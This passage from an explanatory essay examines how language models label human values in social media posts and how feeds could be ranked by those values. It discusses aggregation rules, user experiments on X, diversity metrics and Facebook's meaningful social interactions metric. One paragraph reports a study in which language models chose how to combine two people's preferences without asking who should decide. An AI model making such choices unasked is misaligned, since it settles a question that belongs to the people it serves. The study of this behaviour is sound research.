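The untuned model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, however, found that their untuned model came closer to the average human rating than a single rater did. On about 4,500 of the same posts, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points. Kolluri and colleagues got a similar result with Alexandria's labels.

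The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured distance from an average, and Epstein and colleagues measured whether the model put the values in the same order as a particular person. Suppose a post gets these (invented) scores:

| | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Mean distance from average | Rank correlation with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
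| Average of other raters | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| One emphatic rater | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The model is three times closer to the average, but it ranks achievement as the post's main value. The emphatic rater is far from the average only because she tends to give high scores. A model that gives middling scores will usually do well on distance, because its scores stay close to the average while individual people's often don't. An average is also easier to match than a person, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The prompts also differed, since Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave their model two worked examples and Epstein and colleagues gave their untuned model none.

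Tuning made a large difference. Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people largely agreed. The tuned model matched individuals' ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. Newer models may do better, but a single score can't match both readers when two disagree.

The mistakes models make are not random. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of Schwartz's original ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and one of their first three was right 89.2% of the time. The texts were probably easier than most, since the researchers kept only those on which two other models had agreed. Even so, two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of them.

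When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle about half the time, roughly twice as often as chance would produce. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that misreads a post about tradition is more likely to label it conformity than pleasure. But some errors went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism as benevolence, and only 2.9% of those about benevolence as universalism. A user who raised the weight on equality might therefore miss many posts demanding fair treatment, because the model had classed them as kindness. One model made this mistake with 80% of the universalism texts, so switching models could noticeably change the feed.

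### Labels for each reader

If people see different values in the same post, a platform could predict what each of them will see. Epstein and colleagues do this by asking every user 25 questions. To choose the questions, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all nineteen values, which makes 570 pairs of a post and a value. They subtracted the average rating for each pair, leaving only the disagreements. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of data, and kept the most extreme pair from each of the first 25 patterns.

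One question is how much "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another is how much it reflects pleasure. For each value, another model combines the user's 25 answers with the tuned model's scores to predict the rating this user would give.

The 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement. Since 51 people can differ in at most 50 independent ways, accounting for that much took half the possible patterns. People's readings don't seem to divide into two camps the way ratings of Community Notes mostly do.

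Personalising raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, a much smaller gain than tuning gave. Some of that gain may come from the extra ratings used in training, not from the 25 answers. Epstein and colleagues tested the system on new posts but not new people, so it might work less well for someone who has just joined.

They argue that the method protects privacy because it doesn't need sensitive personal details. But the questions include posts about Palestine, the birth of Christ and being "ULTRA MAGA", so a person's answers could easily hint at their religion or politics. Other posts concern a Republican primary and health care for Korean American veterans, so someone in Jakarta would need a different questionnaire, and her scores would then be hard to compare with an American's.

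Personal labels have a more basic drawback, which is that a value no longer means the same thing for every user. A shared label keeps one meaning but has to overrule somebody. If the platform labels the football player's post as caring, a reader who thinks it is about success will get it when she asks for caring. Personal labels would spare her that, but a company that said it promoted caring around the world would really be promoting whatever each user takes caring to be. Personal labels can also preserve prejudice. If a man never sees any caring in posts by immigrants, a system that learns to label posts as he does will leave out their caring posts when he asks for caring.

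The better choice depends on who sets the weights. Personal labels suit someone adjusting her own feed, because she wants posts that seem caring to her. A platform or community that sets one weight for many people needs a label with a common meaning, as does an auditor checking what a platform promotes. The platform or community could still take disagreement into account, for instance by promoting a post for caring only if most raters see caring in it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest separate classifiers for different groups of users as a compromise, but someone would have to decide who belongs to which group.

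### Whose reading the model has learned

A shared label also reflects somebody's reading of a post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept that their labels may overemphasise Western values, and say this is hard to check when no objectively correct labels exist. Researchers also lack data from other cultures, so *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which tests how well models detect moral foundations in text, uses only English-language datasets.

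The prompt may make the problem worse. According to *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), models typically assume a Western or even an American culture when a question is in English and mentions no culture. The labelling prompt that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used is in English and mentions none, so a model might read the care home post much as an American would, wherever the user lives.

Models also seem to recognise values most easily when people state them in a conventional way. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in 14 countries, each with a different language, to write morals for 14 stories, and had models do the same. The models' morals varied less between languages than the readers' did, although the readers' varied only slightly more between languages than within them. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, it found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9%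 of the readers' morals and 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%.

The gap between the two labellers shows how much the labels depend on a model's threshold. The gap between human and machine writing could matter more for a feed, because if models detect values more readily in text by other models, a feed that promotes values might favour AI-written posts over clumsy but sincere ones by people.

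Pictures can also introduce bias. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models images of the same person in different settings and asked about the person's values. One model's answers mentioned care most often when the person was in a church, and loyalty and purity more often when the person was in a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. Another model's answers hardly changed. The researchers asked about people, not posts, but a labeller that uses images could similarly infer values from the setting of a family photograph.

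Researchers have studied the values models express more than the values they detect. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that three leading models gave more individualist advice than surveys of people's values would suggest, especially for Nigeria, though for Japan the advice was less individualist than the surveys would suggest. Using a Chinese model might not help, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models too. But a model that favours independence in its advice could still recognise obedience in a post.

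Studies of how models label offensive posts come closer to the question, but they disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared groups including men and women, white and non-white annotators, and people with and without degrees. It found no general tendency for models to agree with one group more than another, and the differences were at most about five percentage points. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) also compared regions of the world, and found that all four of its models diverged systematically from annotators in sub-Saharan Africa. Those models were small, and labelling offensiveness is not the same as recognising values. But Schwartz and Bardi's African samples also departed from the usual ranking of values. If labels for values follow the same pattern, they will be least reliable for some of the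 people whose priorities a global platform is already most likely to get wrong.

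## Turning values into a ranking objective

To rank posts, somebody has to decide how to combine a model's scores for nineteen values, such as tradition and caring, into one number for each post. They also have to decide whose priorities that number reflects when people disagree. Both decisions remain even if everyone accepts the model's scores.

### The value score

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues combine a post's labels, v₁ to v₁₉, which run from 0 to 6, with a user's weights, w₁ to w₁₉, which run from −1 to 1. The post's value score for that user is the dot product of the two lists, or the sum of each label times its weight:

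V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

The system sorts posts by V, highest first, and keeps tied posts in the order X gave them. V has the same form as X's engagement score, with labels in place of predicted reactions. For a user who sets the weights to 1 for tradition and 0.25 for personal security, a label of 4 for personal security adds as much to V as a label of 1 for tradition.

Suppose a feed has three posts about marriage. In one, an elder explains why people should marry within the faith. In another, a woman is glad that she married outside it. In the third, a mother says she had misgivings about her daughter's mixed marriage but danced at the wedding. A young woman who wants to marry outside the faith and her uncle, who objects, both read the feed. They accept the same invented labels for the values in each post, and both give caring a weight of 0.5. The niece sets independence to 1 and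 leaves tradition at 0. The uncle sets tradition to 1 and independence to −0.5, because he feels he already hears enough about people doing as they please.

| Post | Tradition | Independence | Caring | Niece's score | Uncle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Woman who married out | 0 | 6 | 2 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Mother who danced | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The uncle's score for the mother's post, for instance, is (1 × 2) + (−0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 4) = 2.5. His feed is in the exact reverse order of his niece's, even though they recognise the same three values, agree on what each post expresses and give caring the same weight.

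Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a stricter method that ranks posts by a user's top value and uses the next one only to break ties. For a user whose top value is caring, a post with a 1 for caring would rank above a post with a 0 for caring and a 6 for everything else. They preferred adding scores because Schwartz thinks people weigh their values against each other.

Adding up the value scores also causes problems. If every weight is 1, a post that scores 2 on each of four values gets 8 and beats a post that scores 6 for caring alone, so the feed may favour posts that express many values weakly. A notice about a changed bus timetable scores 0 and ranks below almost any post that expresses a value. A sum also can't represent a condition. A user who wants posts about national security only when they also show caring would have to raise both weights, and would then get harsh posts about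 security as well as caring posts unrelated to it.

### How much engagement still counts

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave predicted engagement out of the score, but they note that a system could include it as one more weighted term. A simple version is

total = (1 − m) × S + m × V

Here S is the engagement score, V is the value score, and m is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The user gets the engagement feed when m is 0 and the value-ranked feed when m is 1.

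Suppose the niece's engagement scores are 8 for the elder's post, because she would probably argue with him in the replies, 5 for the woman's and 3 for the mother's. The elder's post is the worst by her own values, but it still comes first until the mixing weight m passes 1/3, and it doesn't drop to last until m passes 5/9. The mixing weight determines how much predicted activity a platform will give up to show people what they asked for.

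A published value of m would mean little by itself, because its effect depends on how the scores are scaled. If the platform tripled all its engagement scores, the elder's post would return to the top at m = 0.5, with 12.5 against 11 for the woman's. A company could choose a scale on which values hardly affected the ranking and still truthfully advertise its feed as half engagement and half values.

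Companies also have a commercial reason to keep m low. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues report in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that Facebook cancelled an effort to demote posts that users had judged "bad for the world" because demoting them made people use Facebook less.

Setting m to 1 doesn't remove engagement entirely, because the browser extension that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built can't add posts that X left out. Stray and colleagues describe three points at which a company can bring in a value: when it trains its models, when it decides which changes to launch, and when it serves the feed. The extension works only at the last point. A platform that used V to choose its candidate posts could do much better.

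### One order for two people

As long as the niece and her uncle have separate feeds, they don't have to agree on a ranking. But a platform needs a default for people who never adjust the sliders, and a community with a shared feed needs one ranking for everyone.

The obvious method is to average the weights, which gives 0.5 for tradition, 0.25 for independence and 0.5 for caring. Because V is a sum, scoring the posts with these averages gives the same result as scoring them for each person and averaging the scores. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which combines stakeholders' priorities in this way, points out that the method is utilitarian because it maximises average welfare, no matter how unequally people share it.

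Another method protects whoever is worse off. Du's *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gives the standard version for two people, known as "least misery". It scores each post by the lower of the two people's scores, min(V₁, V₂), and ranks posts from highest to lowest.

A platform could also treat one value as a limit. For example, it could rank posts by their average score but put any post with a 0 for independence at the bottom, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the freedom to choose a spouse.

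| Rule | Elder | Woman who married out | Mother who danced | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | Elder, mother, woman |
| Protect the worse-off | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | Mother, elder, woman |
| Average, with independence as a limit | Held back | 2.5 | 3.75 | Mother, woman, elder |

All three rules start from the same labels and weights, and each produces a different order.

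The average ranks the elder's post first because the uncle's 7 outweighs the niece's 1. This assumes that a point means as much to her as to him, which is doubtful, since he moved three sliders and she moved two. Scaling each person's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1 puts the mother's post first, by 2.29 to 2.08. Scaling them so that their squares add up to 1, as the heart transplant paper does, puts the elder's post back in front, by 3.30 to 3.26. Both methods are meant to give the two people an equal say, and neither is clearly fairer.

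Averaging also rewards exaggeration. The niece has nothing against tradition, but if she pretends to hate it by setting it to −1, the elder's average drops from 4.0 to 1.0 and the mother's post ranks first.

Least misery works well here, since both relatives can live with the mother's post, but it works much less well in a large group. In a community of ten thousand, a single member who set every slider to −1 would probably have the lowest score for nearly every post, so he would largely determine the order, and the blandest posts would come first. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a related rule for keeping everyone's satisfaction at a similar level. On its own, that rule could choose a post that everybody dislikes equally.

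A different problem with the limit is that it would bury many harmless posts, because the labels give a 0 both to posts that oppose a value and to posts that ignore it. The bus timetable scores 0 for independence, and so does the elder's post, although he has only argued for a custom and hasn't stopped anyone from marrying. Among posts about marriage, the limit would mostly affect those by religious conservatives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who sets such a limit state what it rules out, who chose it and whether it affects some groups more than others.

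*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept the utilitarian ideal may often do better with another rule in practice. That seems right, but it leaves open which rule to use. Handing the choice to an AI system doesn't help either. Du gave three language models 1,200 cases in which averaging and least misery favoured different options. When the request didn't mention who should decide how to combine the two people's ratings, the models made a recommendation without asking at least 93% of the time. When the users had told them to ask first, they almost always did. All three models could apply either rule perfectly when instructed, but they differed in which rule they chose on their own.

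A platform could instead use several rankings. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, used data on 876 people who had evaluated six energy policies for a Dutch municipality. Their method lets people form groups with others whose values are close enough to theirs. A single utilitarian compromise left some people very far from their own values, while an egalitarian one narrowed the gaps but served most people less well than grouping did. With a moderate tolerance for differences, the method produced eight groups, one of which ranked supplying the whole country with green energy first while another ranked it last. With the strictest tolerance, it produced 45 groups, many with only one member. This suggests offering a handful of default feeds, which would suit the niece and her uncle better than any average. But the two would then read different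 feeds, and their community may have wanted them to share one.

A shared set of values therefore isn't enough to determine a ranking, which also depends on how much weight each person gives each value, whose weights count, and the formula that combines them. The niece and her uncle can share every value on the list and still disagree about all three.

### Can people tell that a feed follows their values?

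In March 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people can notice the effect of these weights, using 141 American users of X. Each participant filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For each trial, the researchers collected about 270 posts from the participant's own For You feed and showed the top twenty under each of two rankings, side by side and unlabelled. One ranking was X's, and the other gave a weight of 1 to one of the participant's most important values and 0 to all the rest. The participant had to say which feed contained more of that value.

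Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of 564 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each person had four trials, and 36.8% got all four right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100.0% |
| Obeying rules | 16 | 93.8% |
| Protecting nature | 10 | 90.0% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Equality and justice | 55 | 89.1% |
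| Humility | 15 | 86.7% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% |
| Tolerance | 11 | 81.8% |
| Public image | 20 | 80.0% |
| Dependability | 29 | 79.3% |
| Security of society | 45 | 75.6% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 72.6% |
| Personal security | 36 | 69.4% |
| Pleasure | 39 | 69.2% |
| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% |
| Wealth | 8 | 62.5% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Not upsetting people | 17 | 47.1% |

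Some of these rows are based on very little evidence. The perfect result for dominance comes from four trials, and someone guessing at random would get all four right one time in sixteen. The results for wealth, novelty and not upsetting people are compatible with guessing.

Americans disagree more about whether a post expresses caring than about whether it expresses almost any other value, but they recognised a caring feed about nine times in ten. Presumably their disagreements over single posts partly cancel out across a feed of twenty. A designer may therefore be able to produce a recognisably caring feed without settling whether a particular post, such as the football player's thanks to his teacher, expresses caring.

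The low results for pleasure and novelty are probably due more to X's existing feed than to the labels. Pleasure and novelty were the two strongest values in the engagement feeds the researchers measured, so a feed ranked by pleasure doesn't look very different from what X already shows. The test measures how far a feed departs from X's as well as how well it follows a value.

In July 2025 another 250 people set the weights themselves, using sliders. Some could move only one, others up to two, three, four or five, and the rest all nineteen. Each person then tried four times to tell their own feed from X's. Those who had changed one value succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. Within the second group, the number of values changed made no clear difference.

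The 72.6% is slightly below the earlier experiment's result, perhaps because people could now turn values down. When only one value has a weight, the size of the weight doesn't affect the order of the posts, so 0.25 and 1 produce the same feed, but its sign matters a lot. Most posts score 0 for dominance, so turning it down leaves nearly all of them tied and in X's order. The new feed may then differ from X's by only two or three posts.

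The drop to 61.5% should concern anyone who wants a feed to serve many values at once. It may be hard to judge several values together, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, or the values may dilute each other so that none stands out. In a smaller check, the researchers compared value-ranked feeds with randomly shuffled posts instead of X's order. People with all nineteen sliders then succeeded 69.4% of the time, up from 61.0%. X's order may already reflect a little of what these people wanted, which would make it harder to tell apart from their own feed.

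### What people did with the sliders

The 47 people who could use every slider mostly set them in line with their own values. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their settings averaged 0.39 and was positive for 93.6% of them. But a platform that set someone's sliders from a questionnaire would often get them wrong.

Thirteen other people thought aloud while using the sliders, and their comments help explain the gap. One turned up achievement to get posts about AI and found that it also brought a motivational speaker he liked. Another cared about nature but turned it down because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it", so her setting reflected her view of the platform more than her view of nature.

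Chen and colleagues would infer users' values instead of having users set sliders. In their system, language models draft a list of a person's values from a summary of what the person has clicked on or watched, and other models then debate and correct the list. Chen and colleagues argue that this helps a kind person who once clicked on a story about a violent crime, because the system would treat the click as a lapse. The system may well correct for single lapses, but if someone replies angrily to the same sort of post every evening, her history will consistently misrepresent her values, and a debate between models can't reveal what she would have said if asked.

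Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds with X's order, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.06, so the two feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a τ of about 0. It does show that following people's sliders changes the feed drastically, even when X has chosen all the posts.

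All the participants were Americans who used X, and only 12.4% of those in the second experiment were Republicans. Each took part in a single session, so the experiments didn't test how people would feel about their settings after a month of use. Being able to recognise a feed also doesn't show that someone prefers it.

### Values that no single post can have

Alexandria leaves out variety because variety is a property of a whole list, not of a single post. Users seem to see it this way too. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who assembled news feeds judged the balance of perspectives across the whole feed rather than post by post.

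To rank for variety, a system has to score whole lists. One way of doing so is

L = V₁ + cV₂ + c²V₃ + … + d × D

Here V₁ is the value score of the post ranked first, V₂ is the score of the second, and so on. The chance that the reader goes on from one post to the next is c, the number of different topics in the list is D, and the weight on variety is d.

Suppose there is room for three posts. Three candidates praise multiculturalism and have value scores of 6, 6 and 5. A fourth is about a nurse's night shift and scores 4. With c = 0.8 and d = 2, the three posts on multiculturalism have a total score of 6 + 4.8 + 3.2 + 2 = 16.0. Replacing the third with the night-shift post raises the total to 6 + 4.8 + 2.56 + 4 = 17.36, so the night-shift post is chosen. If the top two posts had also been about night shifts, it would have added no variety, and another post would have been chosen instead.

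The value of c can matter a lot. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026), which trades off a post's original score against its credibility, uses 0.8 for someone who sees five posts on average and 0.95 for someone who sees twenty. For the person who sees five, changes a platform makes below the first few posts have almost no effect.

Scoring lists also takes much more computation. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 posts from 270, even ignoring their order, so a practical system fills one place at a time with whichever post adds most to the list so far. Somebody also has to decide what counts as different. Stray and colleagues use political diversity in a news recommender as their worked example. By that measure, a feed with equal numbers of posts from the left and the right would count as diverse even if men in the capital wrote all of them.

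Fairness to creators can depend on more than any one list. According to Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper, Spotify has called a playlist fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. Every playlist on the service could meet this standard even if a particular singer in Lagos never appeared on any of them. A Dutch news publisher in the same paper instead measured coverage, the share of its articles recommended to at least one reader. Measuring coverage would reveal the singer's absence, but it counts an article shown to one person the same as an article shown to a million. To improve either coverage or the distribution of exposure, a platform has to add up results across all its users, which sliders set by individual listeners can't do.

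### Weights that the platform sets

Some harms from a user's feed fall on other people, who can't change that user's value weights. If a man enjoys posts that call the other party's voters vermin, his weights may well promote those posts. Bernstein and colleagues want platforms to add terms for the good of society to the ranking objective and apply them to everyone's feed. They argue that platforms already promote values, mostly individual ones such as enjoyment and stimulation, and should choose those values openly.

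*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method for adding values to a ranking objective. A platform takes a measure that social scientists have already tested, turns it into instructions for a language model, checks the model's ratings against people's, and adds the ratings to the ranking objective. Jia, Lam and colleagues did this for eight anti-democratic attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Each post gets 1 to 3 points for how much it would promote each attitude, so totals range from 8 to 24, and the feed shows posts with the lowest totals first.

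The researchers tested this on 1,380 Americans who leaned towards a party, using a mock feed of 60 political posts from Facebook. People whose feeds put posts with high totals last were 0.25 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than people whose feeds were ranked by engagement, and they spent about as long reading. A repeat with 558 people, using GPT-4's ratings instead of the researchers' own, found an effect of the same size. Hiding the worst posts behind warnings worked less well. Conservatives who saw the warnings became more hostile, so how a platform uses a score can matter as much as the score itself.

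The reordered feed did not significantly reduce support for undemocratic practices, and hostility fell mainly among people with weak party loyalties. Jia and colleagues measured hostility immediately after participants saw a feed made up entirely of political posts. Only field trials can show whether a similar effect occurs in an ordinary feed.

The details of the instructions deserve as much scrutiny as the goal. The instructions for political violence give 2 points out of 3 to a post that doesn't support violence but contains name-calling or exaggeration. The woman whose caste can't draw water from the village well would get 2 points if she called the councillors thieves. The instructions have no rating for a post that supports violence calmly. A platform that used them would partly be promoting good manners rather than democracy, though good manners may also be worth promoting.

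Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't settle who should choose the values. They doubt that one chief executive should, and suggest some mixture of public participation and a bill of rights. The choice matters because a government could have a platform use the same four steps to promote patriotism and deference to authority, which social scientists can also measure. Making a "prodemocratic feed" optional would avoid imposing it on anyone. But Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) points out that very few users change their defaults, so an optional feed would miss most of the people it is meant for.

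Bernstein and colleagues are more optimistic about conflicts between values. They think current feeds are so far from the best possible trade-off that a platform could improve on several values at once, since platforms have never modelled most of these values directly. This is plausible for a feed full of insults that neither the niece nor her uncle wants to read, since removing them would help both. But with the three posts about marriage, every swap that suits one of them is worse for the other.

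## Measuring whether a feed serves the values chosen for it

Suppose a community agrees on weights and decides that its feed should promote caring. A year later, its members could check whether this worked by counting the caring posts in the feed, asking each other whether the feed seems better, testing whether it has made its readers kinder, or looking for changes in the town as a whole. These methods may well give different answers, since a feed can be full of caring posts without changing its readers.

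### Four levels of success

Stray and colleagues give example metrics for each value on their list, along with design changes that might promote it. Different values call for different kinds of evidence. An auditor can measure a feed's diversity without speaking to users, but not their mental health. The table pairs each of four values from the list with a metric that researchers have used.

| Level | Value | Metric | What it can miss |
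|---|---|---|---|
| Content shown | Care and compassion | How strongly the top posts express caring | Whether anyone notices or benefits |
| Users' judgement | Usefulness | Survey answers about recent good and bad experiences | Harms that users enjoy or don't recognise |
| Effects on users | Tolerance | Change in warmth towards political opponents, in a randomised experiment | Effects on people outside the experiment |
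| Effects on society | Safety | Attacks on a minority in each town | Other causes of the attacks |

The Neely Social Media Index measures users' judgement by asking whether they have recently had a bad experience on a platform, seen something bad for the world, connected with someone in a meaningful way, or learned something useful. These answers are a better guide than clicks, but Milli and colleagues point out that some people might still prefer hostile posts after thinking about it.

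The last level is the hardest to measure. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany and found that, when anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used it. The link weakened during local internet outages, which makes it more likely that Facebook contributed. But they studied Facebook as a whole and couldn't isolate the effect of ranking.

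The timing of a measurement also affects its result. Stray and colleagues observe that an entertaining post may satisfy someone at once, while an informative one may prove useful much later, so a survey on the same evening will favour the first. They also regard many of the values they discuss as means to something else. Transparency, for example, matters largely because it helps people make their own choices. A platform could score well on a transparency metric by publishing a long document that nobody reads, which would not help anyone choose.

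### What a feed contains and what the algorithm selects

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measure the content of a feed with what they call value strength. It adds up the posts' scores for a value, with posts near the top counting for more:

value strength = s₀/log₂(2) + s₁/log₂(3) + s₂/log₂(4) + …

Here s₀ is the score of the first post, s₁ the score of the second, and so on. The first post counts in full, the second for 63% of its score, the third for half and the twentieth for 23%. Search engine researchers use the same discount, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. A post that scores 6 for caring adds 6 if it comes first but 3 if it comes third, and a feed of twenty such posts would have a value strength of about 42.

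In the X feeds of people who used all nineteen sliders, pleasure was strongest at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13. Values that focus on the individual averaged 4.14, and those that focus on other people averaged 1.55. Even pleasure was fairly weak, since dividing 8.86 by 7.04, the sum of the twenty discounts, gives an average score of about 1.3 out of 6.

These results seem to conflict with the audit in which Epstein and colleagues found that X gave its biggest boosts to obeying rules, the security of society and tradition. But value strength measures prevalence, or how much of a value the feed contains, while amplification measures selection, or how much a value raises a post's chance of getting into the feed. Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 1,000 posts and the algorithm picks 100 of them:

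| | Posts in the pool | Posts in the feed | Chance of selection | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 400 | 42 | 10.5% | 1.05 |
| Tradition | 50 | 10 | 20.0% | 2.00 |

The average post has a 10% chance of appearing in her feed, so dividing the chance for posts about each value by 10% gives that value's amplification. Her feed has four times as many posts about pleasure as about tradition because people post a lot of jokes and holiday photographs. The algorithm has barely favoured pleasure, but it has doubled the share of posts about tradition.

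X's real boosts were much smaller than in this example but followed a similar pattern. In Epstein and colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient was 0.133 for the group of values that includes security and tradition, and 0.034 for openness to change, which includes novelty. X demoted the group that includes caring (−0.054) and the group that includes wealth (−0.036).

The two studies also used different people, about nine months apart, and different versions of the labelling model. Value strength covers everything in the For You feed, including posts by strangers, while the amplification measure leaves those posts out. So the contrast between prevalence and selection explains how both results can be right, but it may not account for the whole difference.

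Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take their figures as evidence that ranking by engagement favours individualistic values. Value strength alone can't establish this, because it doesn't compare the posts X showed with the others it could have chosen. Epstein and colleagues' data support the claim only weakly. Individualist values as a whole got a slightly bigger boost than collectivist ones (0.023 against 0.002), but X promoted some values of each kind and demoted others.

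The amplification figures for single values are less certain than those for groups. Values tend to appear together in posts, so Epstein and colleagues first reduced the nineteen values to four underlying patterns, which captured 90% of the variation, and then worked back to the single values. Tradition's figure therefore depends partly on posts about the values that usually appear with it. Disagreement between labellers seems not to have biased the figures, since people in the labelling study disagreed no more about posts from the For You feed than about posts from followed accounts.

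A user needs a measure of prevalence to know what she has been reading, but a regulator needs a measure of selection to know what X's algorithm has done, because the company doesn't write the posts it shows.

Both measures depend on accurate labels. When people reordered their feeds with sliders, value strength rose by 4.47 for the group that includes caring, by 3.83 for openness to change, and by about 1.3 for each of the other two groups. But the same model scored the posts for both ranking and evaluation. If it labels flattery as caring, flattery will rise to the top of the feed and the evaluation will wrongly show that the feed has become more caring. A community checking its feed should have people, or at least a different model, label a sample of posts.

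### Variety and common ground

Value strength doesn't measure variety. Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2022) developed RADio, a set of metrics for the diversity of news recommendations. Each metric compares two distributions, such as the share of each political viewpoint in a person's recommendations and its share among all available stories. The gap is 0 if they match and grows as they diverge:

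gap = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. RADio also gives more weight to stories near the top. Suppose half the available stories support the government and half oppose it, and a reader gets two of each. Without position weights, the gap is 0. If the two supportive stories come first, the discount used for value strength raises their weighted share to 64%, and the gap becomes 0.014. This gap is small, but it distinguishes the list from one that alternates between the two sides.

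RADio leaves it to the editor to decide what to compare and whether a large gap is good, so whether a feed succeeds can depend on the editor's theory of democracy. An editor who thinks news should serve each reader's interests will want recommendations to match what that reader has read before, while one who thinks citizens need a shared debate will want different readers' recommendations to match each other.

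Andres Ferraro, Gustavo Ferreira, Fernando Diaz and Georgina Born (2022) proposed a metric for shared experience, which they call commonality. Editors first choose a kind of work that they want everyone to know about, such as films by women. For each user, the metric estimates the chance that the recommendations will make that person familiar with it, and then multiplies the chances together:

C = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

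Suppose a music service with two listeners is trying to help people discover Nigerian singers. If each listener has a 0.5 chance of discovering them, commonality (C), the product of the two chances, is 0.25. If one has a chance of 0.9 and the other 0.1, C falls to 0.09, although the average is the same. A service judged by the average could meet its target by playing Nigerian music only to people who already love it, which commonality penalises. With a million users the product is tiny, so C is useful for comparing two systems but means little by itself.

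Commonality suits values that concern a whole society, such as tolerance, because a town doesn't become tolerant when half its people see only appeals for tolerance and the other half see none. But someone still has to choose the category, and a government could use the same formula to measure how thoroughly it had familiarised everybody with the president's speeches.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

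Facebook's decision in 2018 to favour conversations between friends is the best-documented case of a platform choosing a reasonable value and then a poor metric for it. Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions.

Facebook ranked posts for "meaningful social interactions" by giving points to each kind of response. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The company then adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, a photograph of a grandmother's birthday with 60 likes and two substantial comments would get 120 points, while a post about a hated politician with 10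 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 substantial comments would get 410.

Giving comments more weight than likes made some sense because commenting takes more effort, but a comment earned the same points whether it consoled or insulted someone.

Complaints came from outside the company as well as from its own researchers. European political parties told the company they had shifted towards attacks because attacks now did better. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make worse content, and that their most divisive posts were the ones that spread.

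The company disputed much of this story. A spokeswoman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, which would make little sense if the motive were profit. The documents suggest that the company also had a more self-interested motive, which was to reverse a decline in comments and reshares.

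The spokeswoman was right that the documents don't show how much the change divided people. The complaints came from parties and publishers with their own interests, and Facebook had no comparable country without the new ranking. When Andrew Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Americans' feeds for three months in 2020, they detected no effect on polarisation. But if a company wants a metric to promote meaningful interactions and gets more arguments instead, the metric has failed, even if nobody's politics change.

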